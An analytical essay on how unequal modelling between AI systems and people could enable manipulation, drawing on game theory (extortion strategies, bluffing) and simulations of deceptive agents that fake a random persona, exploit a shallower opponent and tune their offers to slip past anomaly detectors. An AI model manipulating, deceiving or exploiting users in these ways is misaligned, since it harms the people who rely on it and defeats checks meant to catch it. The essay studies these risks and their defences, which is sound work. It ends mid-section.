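# Unequal Understanding Between Humans and AI: Manipulation Risk and the Possibility of Mutual Understanding

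## What does it mean for one mind to model another better than it is modelled?

Two parties have a *modelling asymmetry* when one predicts the other much better than it is predicted in return. Experienced salespeople often have this advantage over their customers, and parents have it over small children. AI systems may come to have it over people in general, because they learn from a vast written record of human behaviour while their own workings remain hard to understand, even for the engineers who build them. That prospect raises the questions of whether the imbalance would let an AI system, or the company that runs it, manipulate people, and whether two minds of very different ability can understand each other at all.

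### A tenant and a chatbot

A tenant might paste her tenancy agreement into a chatbot and ask whether the landlord may keep her deposit. Many people now ask chatbots questions like this. Researchers at the British law-reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026 for JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of the 1,428 who reported a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had asked a chatbot for help with it, and 77 of those shared their conversations. They asked about deposits, dismissals and faulty goods, and they also revealed a lot about themselves. Some wrote that they were frightened of court, or felt "lost and powerless".

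The tenant's chatbot has her contract, her account of the quarrel, her spelling and tone, and perhaps months of earlier conversations. From these it could estimate how much law she knows, how badly she wants to avoid a hearing, and which wording would get her to accept half the money. She can predict that its reply will be fluent and polite, but she has little idea whether a calmer message would have drawn different advice, or whether the system leans towards settlement in general. Asking it won't help much. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what language models say about their own behaviour with how they then behave, and finds that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24 on the paper's scale). Models can describe how AI assistants tend to act, but they are poor at identifying which of those tendencies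 are their own.

A *model of another agent* is whatever lets one party predict how another will act or react. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines it as a function that takes in part of an interaction's history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goals or the type of player it is. If H stands for the history and a for a possible action, a model of the tenant's behaviour estimates P(a | H), the probability that she does a after H. A model can meet this definition without feeling or insight, as does one of the oldest in game theory, from 1951, which simply counts how often the opponent has made each move and predicts the same proportions in future.

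*Theory of mind* is a narrower concept. In their work on chimpanzees, Premack and Woodruff (1978) said that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states, such as intentions, knowledge and doubt, to itself and others. They called it a "theory" because these states can't be observed directly and because inferring them makes predictions possible. A table of past moves contains no theory of mind and is little use in a new situation. But someone who knows that a tenant believes her deposit is already lost can guess how she will respond to an offer of half, even if nobody has ever made her such an offer. Agents also differ in *depth of mentalising*, the number of layers of "she thinks that I think" they can track.

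A *capability gap* is a difference in general cognitive ability, and it may or may not come with a modelling asymmetry. In Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, the law professor Julian Nyarko describes a test in which sixteen contract law professors wrote forty student-style questions, answered one another's, and chose between pairs of unlabelled answers. They preferred the answer from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, about 75% of the time. So the tenant's chatbot may well give her a better answer than a professor would. But the test covered only one skill, and didn't measure whether the system could predict the professors. A chess engine can beat its owner without any model of him, and a con artist of ordinary intelligence may read a brilliant physicist very well. The party with the better model of the other is the *stronger modeller*, and the party with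 the worse one is the *weaker modeller*, regardless of which is more intelligent.

### Data, depth and concepts

One mind can model another better than it is modelled in return because it has more data about the other, reasons more deeply about it, or uses concepts that the other lacks.

The data advantage is the easiest to document, but a party can hold a great deal of data about someone and still have a poor model of her. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) audited the notes that ChatGPT stores about its users and found that the system had written over 95% of them without an explicit request. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested whether an open model, Llama 3.3, could infer users' country, gender and age from the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, after removing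 messages flagged as stating who the users were. The model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses and has a maximum of 1. But it also misidentified half the women as men and about half the Pakistanis as foreigners, often American or British, and it did not correctly identify the age group of any user aged 45 or over. Its guesses relied on stereotypes, such as associating technical skill with Western men and good English with Americans. Llama 3.3 is well behind current systems, which may do better.

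*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) lists seven asymmetries between people and conversational agents, most of which concern data or depth of reasoning. Three concern data. The agent may hold a profile of the user while she sees only a persona (familiarity), and it may read her mood from her voice and face while faking its own emotions (emotion). The platform can also record which tactics work on her over many conversations, while each agent looks new to her (continuity). Two concern reasoning, since developers may train the agent in sales, negotiation and psychology (strategy), and it may outthink and outplan her (intelligence). The remaining two are that the agent can cite more facts than she can check on the spot (information) and that she may defer to it because she thinks it is smarter (authority). These two can influence her even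 if the agent has no model of her, so they have more to do with influence in general than with modelling.

Rosenberg's forecasts are mainly about AI in augmented-reality glasses, and he writes as though the user were alone with the agent. Users usually have other sources of help. Chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey drew on 3.7 sources on average, and only 6% relied on the chatbot alone.

Economists study differences in depth of reasoning with *level-k* models, in which each player reasons one step beyond the opponent she imagines. A landlord who foresees that the tenant will treat his first offer as an opening bid can start lower. The tenant misreads him if she considers only the offer itself. But she would understand his reasoning at once if someone explained it, because it uses only ideas she already has.

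A lack of concepts is harder to repair. The economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) gives the fullest account of it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers. Economists have long studied *asymmetric information*, where the parties describe the world in the same terms but know different facts. The seller of a car knows that it has a bad gearbox and the buyer doesn't, but both know what a bad gearbox is, so the buyer can ask, inspect or demand a warranty. Under what Brunnermeier calls *asymmetric understanding*, one party acts on a representation of the world that the other cannot translate into her own categories. The second party does not know what to ask about, and a contract written in her terms may be unable to specify what matters.

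He builds this on a definition of understanding. Take a question that specifies a quantity a to determine, a set of interventions under which the answer must hold, and a tolerance ε for error. An agent with representation M understands the matter if, for every correct refinement M′ of M and every intervention i in the set,

‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε.

One party understands another, for some class of questions, if adding more true detail to its model of the other would not change its answers enough to matter. Understanding between two parties is asymmetric for those questions if the first understands how the second will respond, but the second's best available model of the first fails this test, so the second systematically misreads the first.

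Brunnermeier's main illustration is the thirty-seventh move in the second game between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. The asymmetry disappeared once they had worked out the move's logic, so such gaps can close. But the example fits the definition less well than Brunnermeier suggests. The definition requires a better grasp of the opponent's responses, and although AlphaGo had learned from human games before it improved by playing itself, the move showed a better grasp of Go.

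A system can be opaque without modelling others better than they model it. An erratic black box understands nothing, and if two trading systems cannot predict each other, neither has the advantage. Opacity also doesn't always prevent prediction. Doctors could predict aspirin's effects well enough during the seven decades before anyone explained its mechanism in 1971, because aspirin does not adapt to whoever is studying it, whereas an AI agent may.

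Raghuram Rajan, in his *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, asked whether people are any less opaque or misaligned than AI, and whether the contest will really be between humans and AI when both sides can have AI. People are opaque too, but lawyers and regulators have names for most of the ways they misbehave. Having AI on both sides changes the problem more. If a tenant has her own chatbot read her landlord's letters, the landlord may no longer outmatch her, but she now has to rely on the chatbot.

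### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Suppose the chatbot's reply leads the tenant to accept half her deposit. If the reply quotes the relevant clause, sets out the likely cost of a claim and leaves her able to check both, it is *persuasion*, because it gives her reasons she can inspect and reject. If it dwells on how humiliating a hearing can be, because fear seems to work on her, it is *manipulation*, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning rather than engaging it. If it invents a deadline to hurry her, it is *deception*, which means deliberately causing a false belief. Deception is only one means of manipulation, and true statements can also be used to manipulate. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they are told it has a 90% survival rate than when they are told it has a 10% fatality rate.

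*Personalisation* means adapting a message to what the sender knows or infers about the individual, and it can serve any of these. One person in the JUSTICE study pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". A reply written for that person helps them reason.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that philosophers do not agree on what manipulation is. One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Read literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal messages but not guilt trips, while a looser reading covers even graphic warnings about smoking and a smart suit at a job interview. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, but a teenager who manipulates by nagging for a new phone does so openly. Other accounts treat manipulation as trickery,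 or as pressure short of coercion. Noggle tries to combine these two by defining manipulation as inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty belief or feeling, or a choice against one's better judgement.

It is also unclear whether software without intentions can manipulate anyone. Noggle imagines an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps those that raise purchases or engagement. It could easily settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a salesman used them. One could deny that this is manipulation because the algorithm has no intent, or stop requiring intent. Michael Klenk's proposal is probably the most useful for machines. On his account, manipulators are careless about whether their method reveals reasons to the person they influence. Developers can check a system for this carelessness by looking at what they trained it to maximise, without first settling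 whether it has intentions.

### Understanding, reliance and trust

For the exchange to go well, the tenant and the chatbot should at least be able to predict each other. She might learn, for example, that it always recommends a letter before a claim. She understands more if she knows the reason for the letter, because she can then tell when the advice ought to change. They share concepts if "fair wear and tear" covers roughly the same stains and scratches for both, so that either can correct a misreading. Brunnermeier requires about this much for shared understanding. The two conceptual maps need not be identical, or even right, so long as each translates well enough into the other. The most demanding level of understanding is knowing what it is like to be the other, and it is unclear whether being a chatbot is like anything.

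These grades are not strictly ordered. A widow may know exactly how a friend's grief feels and still fail to predict what the friend will do. For practical purposes, *mutual understanding* means that each party can predict the other, grasp the other's reasons and correct misreadings. How well they must do this depends on the context, since recovering a deposit requires less mutual understanding than raising a child.

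People also act on advice that they do not understand. *Mere reliance* requires only an expectation that something will perform, as with an alarm clock. *Trust* means relying on someone's good will or commitments when their failure would cause harm to the person relying on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a dispute over what exactly separates the two. Annette Baier holds that the difference is good will, which is why people can be betrayed by those they trust but only disappointed by what they merely rely on. Critics reply that people trust strangers without presuming any good will, and some of these critics propose moral commitment instead. Past a certain point, the more closely someone monitors another person, the less she trusts him.

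Press Portal's *People Trust Legal Advice Generated By Chatgpt More Than A Lawyer* (2025), an article by the researchers themselves, reports three experiments with 288 people. Participants were as willing to act on ChatGPT's legal advice as on a lawyer's, and more willing to act on ChatGPT's when they did not know which was which. Although the headline uses the word "trust", willingness to act on advice is reliance, and people could rely on ChatGPT without having any view about its good will. *Verification* requires neither trust nor insight into the adviser, since a tenant, for example, can check a legal claim against the statute.

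### The worry as an argument

The fear of manipulation can now take a form that evidence could overturn:

1. AI systems will come to predict people much better than people predict them.
2. A party that predicts another much better has the power to steer the other's choices, including by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning.
3. The AI system, or whoever owns it, will have a motive to use that power against people's interests.
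4. The people on the weaker side will not notice.
5. So AI systems will manipulate people, and people will not stop them.

A test of the claim about prediction has to measure how well each party predicts the other, since a system that predicts people well might also be easy to predict. The claim about steering needs separate support, because prediction alone gives no control, just as a forecaster who predicts rain cannot stop it. Understanding in Brunnermeier's sense comes closer to control, since it includes knowing how the other party responds to interventions. Game theorists have proved that a better model of an opponent lets a player exploit them in certain games, and experimenters have measured how far AI can shift people's opinions, but neither result shows what would happen to the tenant.

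An AI system may not need much of a model of a person to steer them. Rosenberg describes the AI Manipulation Problem as a feedback loop in which a system tries to influence someone, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. A thermostat also works by feedback, without a model of the house it heats. If such loops are effective on people, AI systems could steer them without predicting them especially well beforehand, and evidence that AI misreads people would be less reassuring about manipulation risk than it seems.

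Companies have the most visible motive to manipulate users. Zaman and Garimella describe chatbot providers shifting from subscriptions to advertising, and advertisers pay to change people's behaviour. Manipulation by an AI system with its own aims would call for different remedies.

ChatGPT's users did not ask for most of the notes it keeps on them, which suggests that many have no clear idea what it has stored. But people often give in to a guilt trip even when they recognise it, so the argument should also cover influence that people notice and fail to resist. Noticing also depends partly on prediction, because a system that models people well is better able to find influence they will miss.

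## Why can the party with the better model exploit the other, and when can it not?

Predicting an opponent is useful because the best move usually depends on what the opponent does. In simple games, one can calculate exactly how useful prediction is and what the opponent can do to counter it.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same moment. One of them, the matcher, wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and pays him 1 if they don't. Suppose she can predict his choice with probability p. She plays whatever she predicts, so her average gain per round is

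p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

If she is right 70% of the time, she gains 0.4 a round on average, or about 40 over a hundred rounds. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses, so he loses about 40.

He can stop this by tossing his coin instead of choosing a side. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time, so p falls to 0.5 and her gain falls to zero. This works even if he doesn't understand her and is less clever than she is. A computer can replace the coin by using a fixed rule to produce a *pseudorandom* sequence, which takes an enormous amount of computation to tell from a truly random one. According to *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), a paper on games that count the effort of thinking against a player's payoff, such a sequence is random enough against any opponent who can't spare that computation.

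A player with no source of randomness can be exploited. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang consider opponents that are *finite automata*, machines with finitely many internal states whose next move depends only on their current state. They prove that a single efficient strategy can learn to beat every such machine at matching pennies, in a number of rounds that grows only moderately with the machine's size. The machine cannot punish the learner for experimenting, since whichever side of the coin it plays, she could have won the round by matching it.

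A player in matching pennies can toss a coin without doing worse, because heads is as good as tails, but in most choices one option is better than the other. A tenant whose landlord offers to return half her deposit could make herself unpredictable by tossing a coin over whether to accept, but half the time she would do what she thinks is worse for her. The players in matching pennies also have no common interest, whereas a tenant and a landlord would usually both like to avoid a hearing. The game therefore makes unpredictability look like an easier defence than it normally is, and overstates how far the two sides' interests conflict.

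### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

The *prisoner's dilemma* involves both conflict and common interest. Each player either cooperates or defects. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting pays better whatever the other player does. When the same two players meet repeatedly with no known end, each can reward or punish the other, which makes cooperation possible. The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move and, over a long game, leaves both players with the same average score.

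Most theorists assumed that no simple strategy could force an opponent into an unfair split. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that some do. They call the players X (she) and Y (he). X looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. One of their extortionate strategies uses these numbers:

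| Previous round | Probability that X cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 1/2 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If X plays this way, the long-run average scores satisfy

s_X − 1 = 3 (s_Y − 1)

whatever Y does. The 1 is what each player gets from mutual defection, and the 3 is the *extortion factor*. For every point that Y earns above 1, X earns three.

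This is easy to check when Y always cooperates. Every round ends in either mutual cooperation or X defecting. Let c be the share of rounds that end in mutual cooperation. X cooperates with probability 11/13 after such a round and 7/26 after the other kind, so in the long run c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), which gives c = 7/11. Y scores an average of 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91, per round. X scores the same plus 5 × 4/11 from the rounds in which she defects, or about 3.73. If X always cooperated too, each would score 3.

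The general proof uses a determinant, a single number calculated from a square grid of numbers. Press and Dyson show that any weighted sum of the two players' scores is proportional to a determinant in which X's strategy alone fixes one column and the payoffs fix another. A determinant is zero whenever two of its columns are proportional. So X chooses probabilities that make her column proportional to the payoff column, and the weighted sum is then zero regardless of Y's column. In the example, her column is (−4, −13, 7, 0) divided by 26, and those four numbers are the values of (X's payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1) in the four possible outcomes.

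Suppose Y tries small changes to his strategy and keeps those that raise his score. Cooperating more raises his score, so he does more of it until he cooperates fully. It also raises X's score by three times as much, but Y isn't looking at X's score. Press and Dyson simulated this ten times with an extortion factor of 5, varying how easily Y could change each part of his strategy, and every run ended with X scoring 3.94 and Y scoring 1.59. They didn't prove that this must always happen, but they found no case in which Y stopped short of full cooperation.

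A player with a theory of mind can do better, because he sees X's strategy as something she has chosen and could change. He can refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms. If he always defects, both scores drop to 1, so he loses 0.91 points a round and she loses 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. But if X has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention, refusing lowers his score without getting him better terms. That may be part of why extortionate programs did better than generous ones in the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* when the games were long and people knew they were playing a computer.

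X does exploit a naive player in this result, but she needs almost no model of him. Her four numbers work on anybody, and all she has to know about Y is that he adjusts his play to raise his own score. Her advantage therefore comes from understanding the game. Extra data about the opponent doesn't help either. Press and Dyson prove that a player who remembers the last thousand rounds has no advantage over an opponent who remembers only the last one, so long as the same game repeats indefinitely. If X remembers only the last round, she can't react to earlier ones, and anything Y does because of them affects her only as random variation would.

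Extortion has limits even against a compliant opponent. As the extortion factor rises, X's best score approaches 13/3 (about 4.33), but Y's approaches 1, which leaves Y no reason to cooperate. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an online discussion of the paper, the theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak point out that if two extortioners meet and each insists on a larger surplus than the other, the only scores that satisfy both give neither any surplus. Dyson was struck by a computer tournament in which an extortionate strategy won many of its matches but finished with a low total score, while a related generous strategy won few matches but finished with a high total. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments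 and found none that did well in all of them.

The exploitation depended on only one player knowing about these strategies. If both understand them, they can use them to maintain cooperation. Each can fix the other's score anywhere between 1 and 3. In the same discussion, Press describes a treaty in which each sets the other's score to 3 and, if his own score drops, lowers the other's by the same amount for the same length of time. Neither gains by cheating, because neither controls his own score.

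### Posing as a random player

X could exploit Y without knowing what he believed. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates a player who does track the other's beliefs and tries to make them false. Its main example is a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing for that round.

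The receiver starts out believing that the sender is one of three simple types. One type makes random offers. The other two want to keep as much as they can, and they start with very low offers and raise them after a rejection. Each has a threshold, the least it wants to keep for itself, which is 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. The receiver should reject low offers from a threshold sender to push the next ones up. It should accept any offer from a random sender, because rejecting one doesn't affect the next.

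A sender who can simulate this reasoning can exploit it by opening with a fairly generous offer. A threshold sender would almost never make such an offer, so the receiver concludes that it is dealing with a random sender. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting, because a random sender is as likely to make one generous offer followed by eleven mean ones as any other sequence of twelve offers, each with probability (1/11)¹². In the simulations, the receiver never detected the deception. On average, the sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on its threshold.

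The sender gives something up early to create a false belief in the receiver and profits from that belief later, much as a con artist lets the mark win the first few hands. The opening offer makes sense only if the sender can predict what the receiver will infer from it and how that inference will change what the receiver accepts.

### Why the receiver cannot see the trick

Alon and colleagues number players by their depth of mentalising. The three simple senders have depth −1 because they don't model the receiver. The receiver has depth 0 because it has beliefs about which of those senders it faces. The deceptive sender has depth 1 because it has beliefs about the receiver's beliefs. In general, a player of depth k models the other as a player of depth k − 1, who models a player of depth k − 2, and so on down to −1.

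The receiver updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(type | offers) ∝ P(offers | type) × P(type).

This rule moves probability among the types on the receiver's list. A type that isn't on the list starts with a probability of zero, and zero times anything is zero, so no sequence of offers can make the receiver suspect it.

The receiver also can't just add the deceptive sender to its list of types. A full description of that sender includes its simulation of the receiver, along with the receiver's list. To hold that description, the receiver would need beliefs about someone else's beliefs about its own beliefs, which by definition would make it a player of depth 2. Alon and colleagues attribute this limit to logic, relate it to the paradoxes of self-reference, and conclude that shallower players in such models can't correctly infer the intentions of deeper ones.

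That conclusion is right about the players in the model, but it depends on their relative depth, because a player of depth 2 has no trouble with a deceiver of depth 1. Alon and colleagues show this in a second, zero-sum game in which one player picks a row and the other a column of a payoff table. There are two possible tables, and only the row player may know which one is in force. A row player of depth 1 bluffs by opening with the move that would be natural under the other table. A column player of depth 0 is fooled and picks a column where it loses 4. A column player of depth 2 recognizes the bluff and picks a column where it wins 2 from the bluffer in each round. The bluffer doesn't understand why it is losing and attributes the column player's choices to random error. It could have guaranteed itself at least 0 by playing honestly.

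The benefit of each extra layer of reasoning about an opponent seems to shrink, so the deepest player won't necessarily win. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) cite earlier research in which agents with first- and second-order theory of mind beat shallower opponents, but deeper layers added little. They therefore limited their own agents to second-order reasoning. The agents played a game with secret teams, and some earned a bonus for actions that would make an observer less likely to guess their team. The bonus was enough to make these agents effective deceivers, and they also did better at the game.

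It makes sense that the benefit tails off, because an extra level of reasoning helps only against opponents who are already reasoning at the level below, and there are fewer of them at each higher level. Going too deep can also backfire. Each player in Alon's model assumes that its partner is exactly one level below it, so a partner who is two levels below will also behave unexpectedly. Deeper reasoning may still help in situations that neither side knows well. Harmen de Weerd and his co-authors concluded in 2022 that higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations.

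In every case of deception that Alon and colleagues simulated, the deceiver only had to track one more layer of "she thinks that I think" than the other party. So an AI system's advantage over people probably won't come from tracking ten layers.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The receiver can't work out what the sender is doing, but it may still notice that the sender isn't behaving like anyone it knows. Alon and colleagues base a defence on this, comparing the sender to a parasite that gets into an ants' nest by looking like an ant. The guards may not know what the parasite is, but they can see that it eats and does no work.

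The defence has an alarm and a response. After each round, the alarm applies two tests to every type of sender on the receiver's list. The first checks whether the offers so far look typical of that type. The program generates many sequences that such a sender might have produced, compresses them and the real sequence with gzip, a common file-compression tool, and compares how much they shrink. Repetitive data shrink more than random data, so a supposedly random sender who keeps offering a tenth will stand out. The second test compares the receiver's total earnings with what it would normally have earned from that type by now. A type that fails either test is permanently removed from the list.

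Once the list is empty, the receiver concludes that it can't model its opponent and stops acting on its beliefs about them. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every remaining offer, so neither player gets anything more. In the zero-sum game, it switches to the move with the best guaranteed result, since any loss to the opponent is a gain for the receiver.

This works despite the logical limit because the receiver only has to know how its familiar types behave, and doesn't need a description of the deceptive sender. The sender can't imitate one of those types perfectly and still profit. If it behaved exactly like a random sender, for example, it would give away half the money on average. To gain from the disguise, it has to depart from it at some point, and the alarm detects that departure.

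In Alon and colleagues' model, the sender can simulate the alarm along with everything else about the receiver. The threat works because a sender that foresees the walkout has a reason to offer more. In the simulations, the sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total income within the normal range. The ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender with the higher threshold often refused to play, because an offer good enough to avoid the alarm was no longer worth making.

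A fall in the ratio can make the defence look slightly more successful than it is. If both players earn less and the sender loses more, the ratio improves even though the receiver is poorer. This happened in some cases when Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for the two tests. Against the sender with the lower threshold, some combinations left the receiver about as well off as without the defence, but others cut its reward by more than half. They accept that the outcome is fairer but may be less lucrative.

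The defence also produces false alarms. With strict settings, the receiver mistakes a truly random sender for an impostor and walks out. Walking out can't change a random sender's offers, so the receiver only loses money. A random sender offers 0.5 on average, so a receiver who accepts everything can expect about 6 units over 12 rounds. A false alarm after round four would cost it about 4 units. Looser settings avoid this but make it easier for a real deceiver to exploit the receiver. No combination of settings was best against all the senders, and the receiver has to choose one before it knows which sender it faces.

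The alarm can also go off when a sender is unusually generous, because earnings above the normal range count as a mismatch. One could switch off the response to high earnings, but Alon and colleagues point out that generosity may be the first stage of a longer con, like the witch feeding Hansel and Gretel. They also suggest that an oversensitive alarm could produce something like paranoia, in which a person sees plots everywhere without any elaborate theory of what others are thinking.

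### When interests overlap

In all these cases the stronger modeller had something to gain from the other's mistake. Alon and colleagues break the effect of influence into parts, which makes it easier to see where that motive comes in. Roughly, the later effect on my payoff of something I do now is

(change in your belief) × (change in your choice) × (change in my payoff),

where the first factor is how much my action changes your belief, the second is how much the belief changes what you choose, and the third is how much your choice changes what I get. A better model of you tells me more about the first two factors. The third depends on our interests. If I gain when you choose well, then the same knowledge that would let me mislead you most effectively lets me inform you most effectively. In a fully cooperative game, as Alon and colleagues say, influencing someone's beliefs usually means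 telling them something they didn't know.

This applies to the tenant and her chatbot. Suppose it infers from her messages that she has forgotten the photographs she took when she moved in. If whoever runs the chatbot benefits when she recovers her money, that inference is useful to her. If a landlords' association runs it, the chatbot can use the same inference to avoid mentioning the photographs. She can't tell which situation she is in from how well it understands her.

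In practice, the interests of the two parties are rarely fully aligned or fully opposed. The company behind a chatbot may want its customers to be satisfied and also want them to stay online longer than is good for them. A system that models its users well will then both help and exploit them, and the balance depends on how the company makes money and what it rewards the system for in training. A user who has received excellent advice about her deposit has learned something about the system, but little about how it will behave when it recommends a paid service.

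### The tyranny of the weak

Overlapping interests also give the weaker party power, and sometimes that power comes from being weak. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) studied a repeated game between a player who can carry out any strategy and one who is restricted to finite automata. The unlimited player has one strategy that is best against every machine. In effect, it is to work out which machine the opponent is using and then play the best reply. In some games the limited player can exploit this, in what Gilboa and Samet call blackmail, by choosing a machine to which the best reply also suits the limited player.

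In Seeman's *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (2013), two players see the same large number and each decides whether to factor it, or find the smaller numbers that multiply to make it. If both do, each gets 1. If only one does, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither does, both lose 10. One player has a quantum computer that can factor large numbers, while the other has an ordinary computer that can't. Both know that the player with the ordinary computer won't factor the number, so the stronger player factors it to avoid losing 10. The stronger player gets 1 and the weaker player gets 3.

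Suppose someone now offers the weaker player a free quantum computer. If he takes it, he can no longer claim to be unable to help, and the game gains two new equilibria (outcomes in which neither player would want to change strategy alone) in which he gets only 1. He might do best to refuse the offer. Seeman finds the same pattern among students who share a mark for joint work. A student who can't answer the last three of ten questions leaves all ten to his partner. If he could answer them, he might end up doing all ten himself. People in this position even have a reason to pretend to be less able than they are.

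Two players can both benefit when both are limited to simple strategies. Suppose they know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly N times. Both defect in the last round, because neither can be punished for it later. This leaves no cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that cooperation becomes an equilibrium if both players are machines with too few states to count to N and both know this. The argument from the last round then fails, because neither player can carry out a strategy that depends on knowing when the last round is.

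A simple player may also be hard to learn. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that works like a combination lock. It defects until its opponent plays a particular sequence of moves, and only then starts to cooperate. A lock with a 20-move sequence needs only 21 states, but whatever method the learner uses, some such lock will still be unopened after a million rounds. Other machines are "vengeful" and punish her forever for a single early move, so experimenting may itself ruin her prospects. The formula 2p − 1 takes the quality of the prediction as given and leaves out what the learner loses in reaching it, which can be a great deal in games like these.

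None of this helps in a purely competitive game, because weakness is an advantage only when the stronger player also has something to lose from a breakdown. Gilboa and Samet prove that in a repeated zero-sum game the unlimited player can push any machine's long-run payoff down to the level the machine could have guaranteed itself. Seeman proves that becoming more capable can't leave a player worse off in any game where the two payoffs always add up to the same total. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) describes a contest in which the player with more computing power can win.

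The weak player in Seeman's game has the advantage of commitment. He can't change his behaviour, so the other player has to work around it, and it doesn't much matter who is cleverer. An extortioner who leaves a fixed strategy in place has the same advantage, as does the receiver who will walk out if the alarm goes off. *Outlearning extortioners* applies the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, where "unbending" strategies can steer an adapting extortioner towards fairness. A tenant can do something similar by telling her landlord that she never agrees to a settlement on the day she receives it. She needs no insight into his tactics to follow this rule, and it removes the advantage of rushing her. It helps if he knows that she means it, which is more likely the better he can read her.

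### How closely do people resemble these players?

The players in these models are much simpler than people, mostly in ways that make them easier to exploit. Alon's receiver has a fixed depth, which it can't increase however often it loses. A person who heard about the trick with the generous opening offer would quickly understand it and look out for it next time. The logical barrier applies to a player who must choose from a fixed list of explanations, but people can add to the list, usually because someone else tells them what to add.

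Learning doesn't always protect a person, though. Press and Dyson's adaptive player learns very well and still gives X everything she wants, because he learns only what raises his own score. To avoid this, he would need to learn what X is doing. Someone who tries different phrasings with a chatbot and keeps those that get the most satisfying answers is learning the way this player does. Alon and colleagues add that an opponent who knows how a person learns can manipulate that process too. If the person responds by reasoning more deeply, the two may enter an arms race that takes a lot of effort on her part.

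The larger difference is probably that people can consult each other. Alon's receiver meets one sender and has only its own 12 offers to go on. If a hundred receivers compared notes, they would soon see, without any deeper mentalising, that a suspicious number of "random" senders began generously and turned stingy in the second round. The JUSTICE survey found that chatbot users with legal problems do use other sources. But a friend's opinion of one conversation is less useful than a comparison of many, and only the company has many conversations to compare. This is one reason for the interest in disclosure and outside checks.

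People also have motives that the models leave out. In the editors' note to *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind in AI, Alon and three colleagues write that trust, reputation and the risk of ostracism shape how humans reason about one another. A landlord who tricks a tenant, for example, may have to face her neighbours. In the discussion of Press and Dyson's paper, the writer William Poundstone mentions that many people will also give up money to punish someone who has treated them unfairly. A reputation for doing so is useful in these games because it makes the threat of a walkout believable without any special alarm, even though the punishment is a mistake on a narrow view of self-interest.

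But people lack the accurate idea of normal behaviour that Alon's receiver has. The receiver knows exactly how often an honest random sender makes each offer, and it can simulate any number of such senders. A tenant whose chatbot recommends settling doesn't know how often a chatbot with no stake in the matter would recommend it, so she can't tell whether the advice is unusual. Companies also update their systems often, so behaviour that looks odd may only come from a new version. Any alarm she set would go off either hardly ever or all the time.

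Withdrawal may also be harder for people than for the receiver, who loses at most the rest of a 12-round game. A person who depends on an AI system for her work, or confides in it every evening, loses much more by leaving, and a system that models her well may be able to predict that she will stay.

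## Do AI systems now model people better than people model them?

How well an AI system can predict a person depends on what it has to predict. Current systems are good at forecasting the average behaviour of large groups and the next choice in a repetitive task. They are weaker at predicting what a particular person believes or feels, or how she will act in a situation new to her. People's predictions about AI also vary in accuracy, and users can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

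### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

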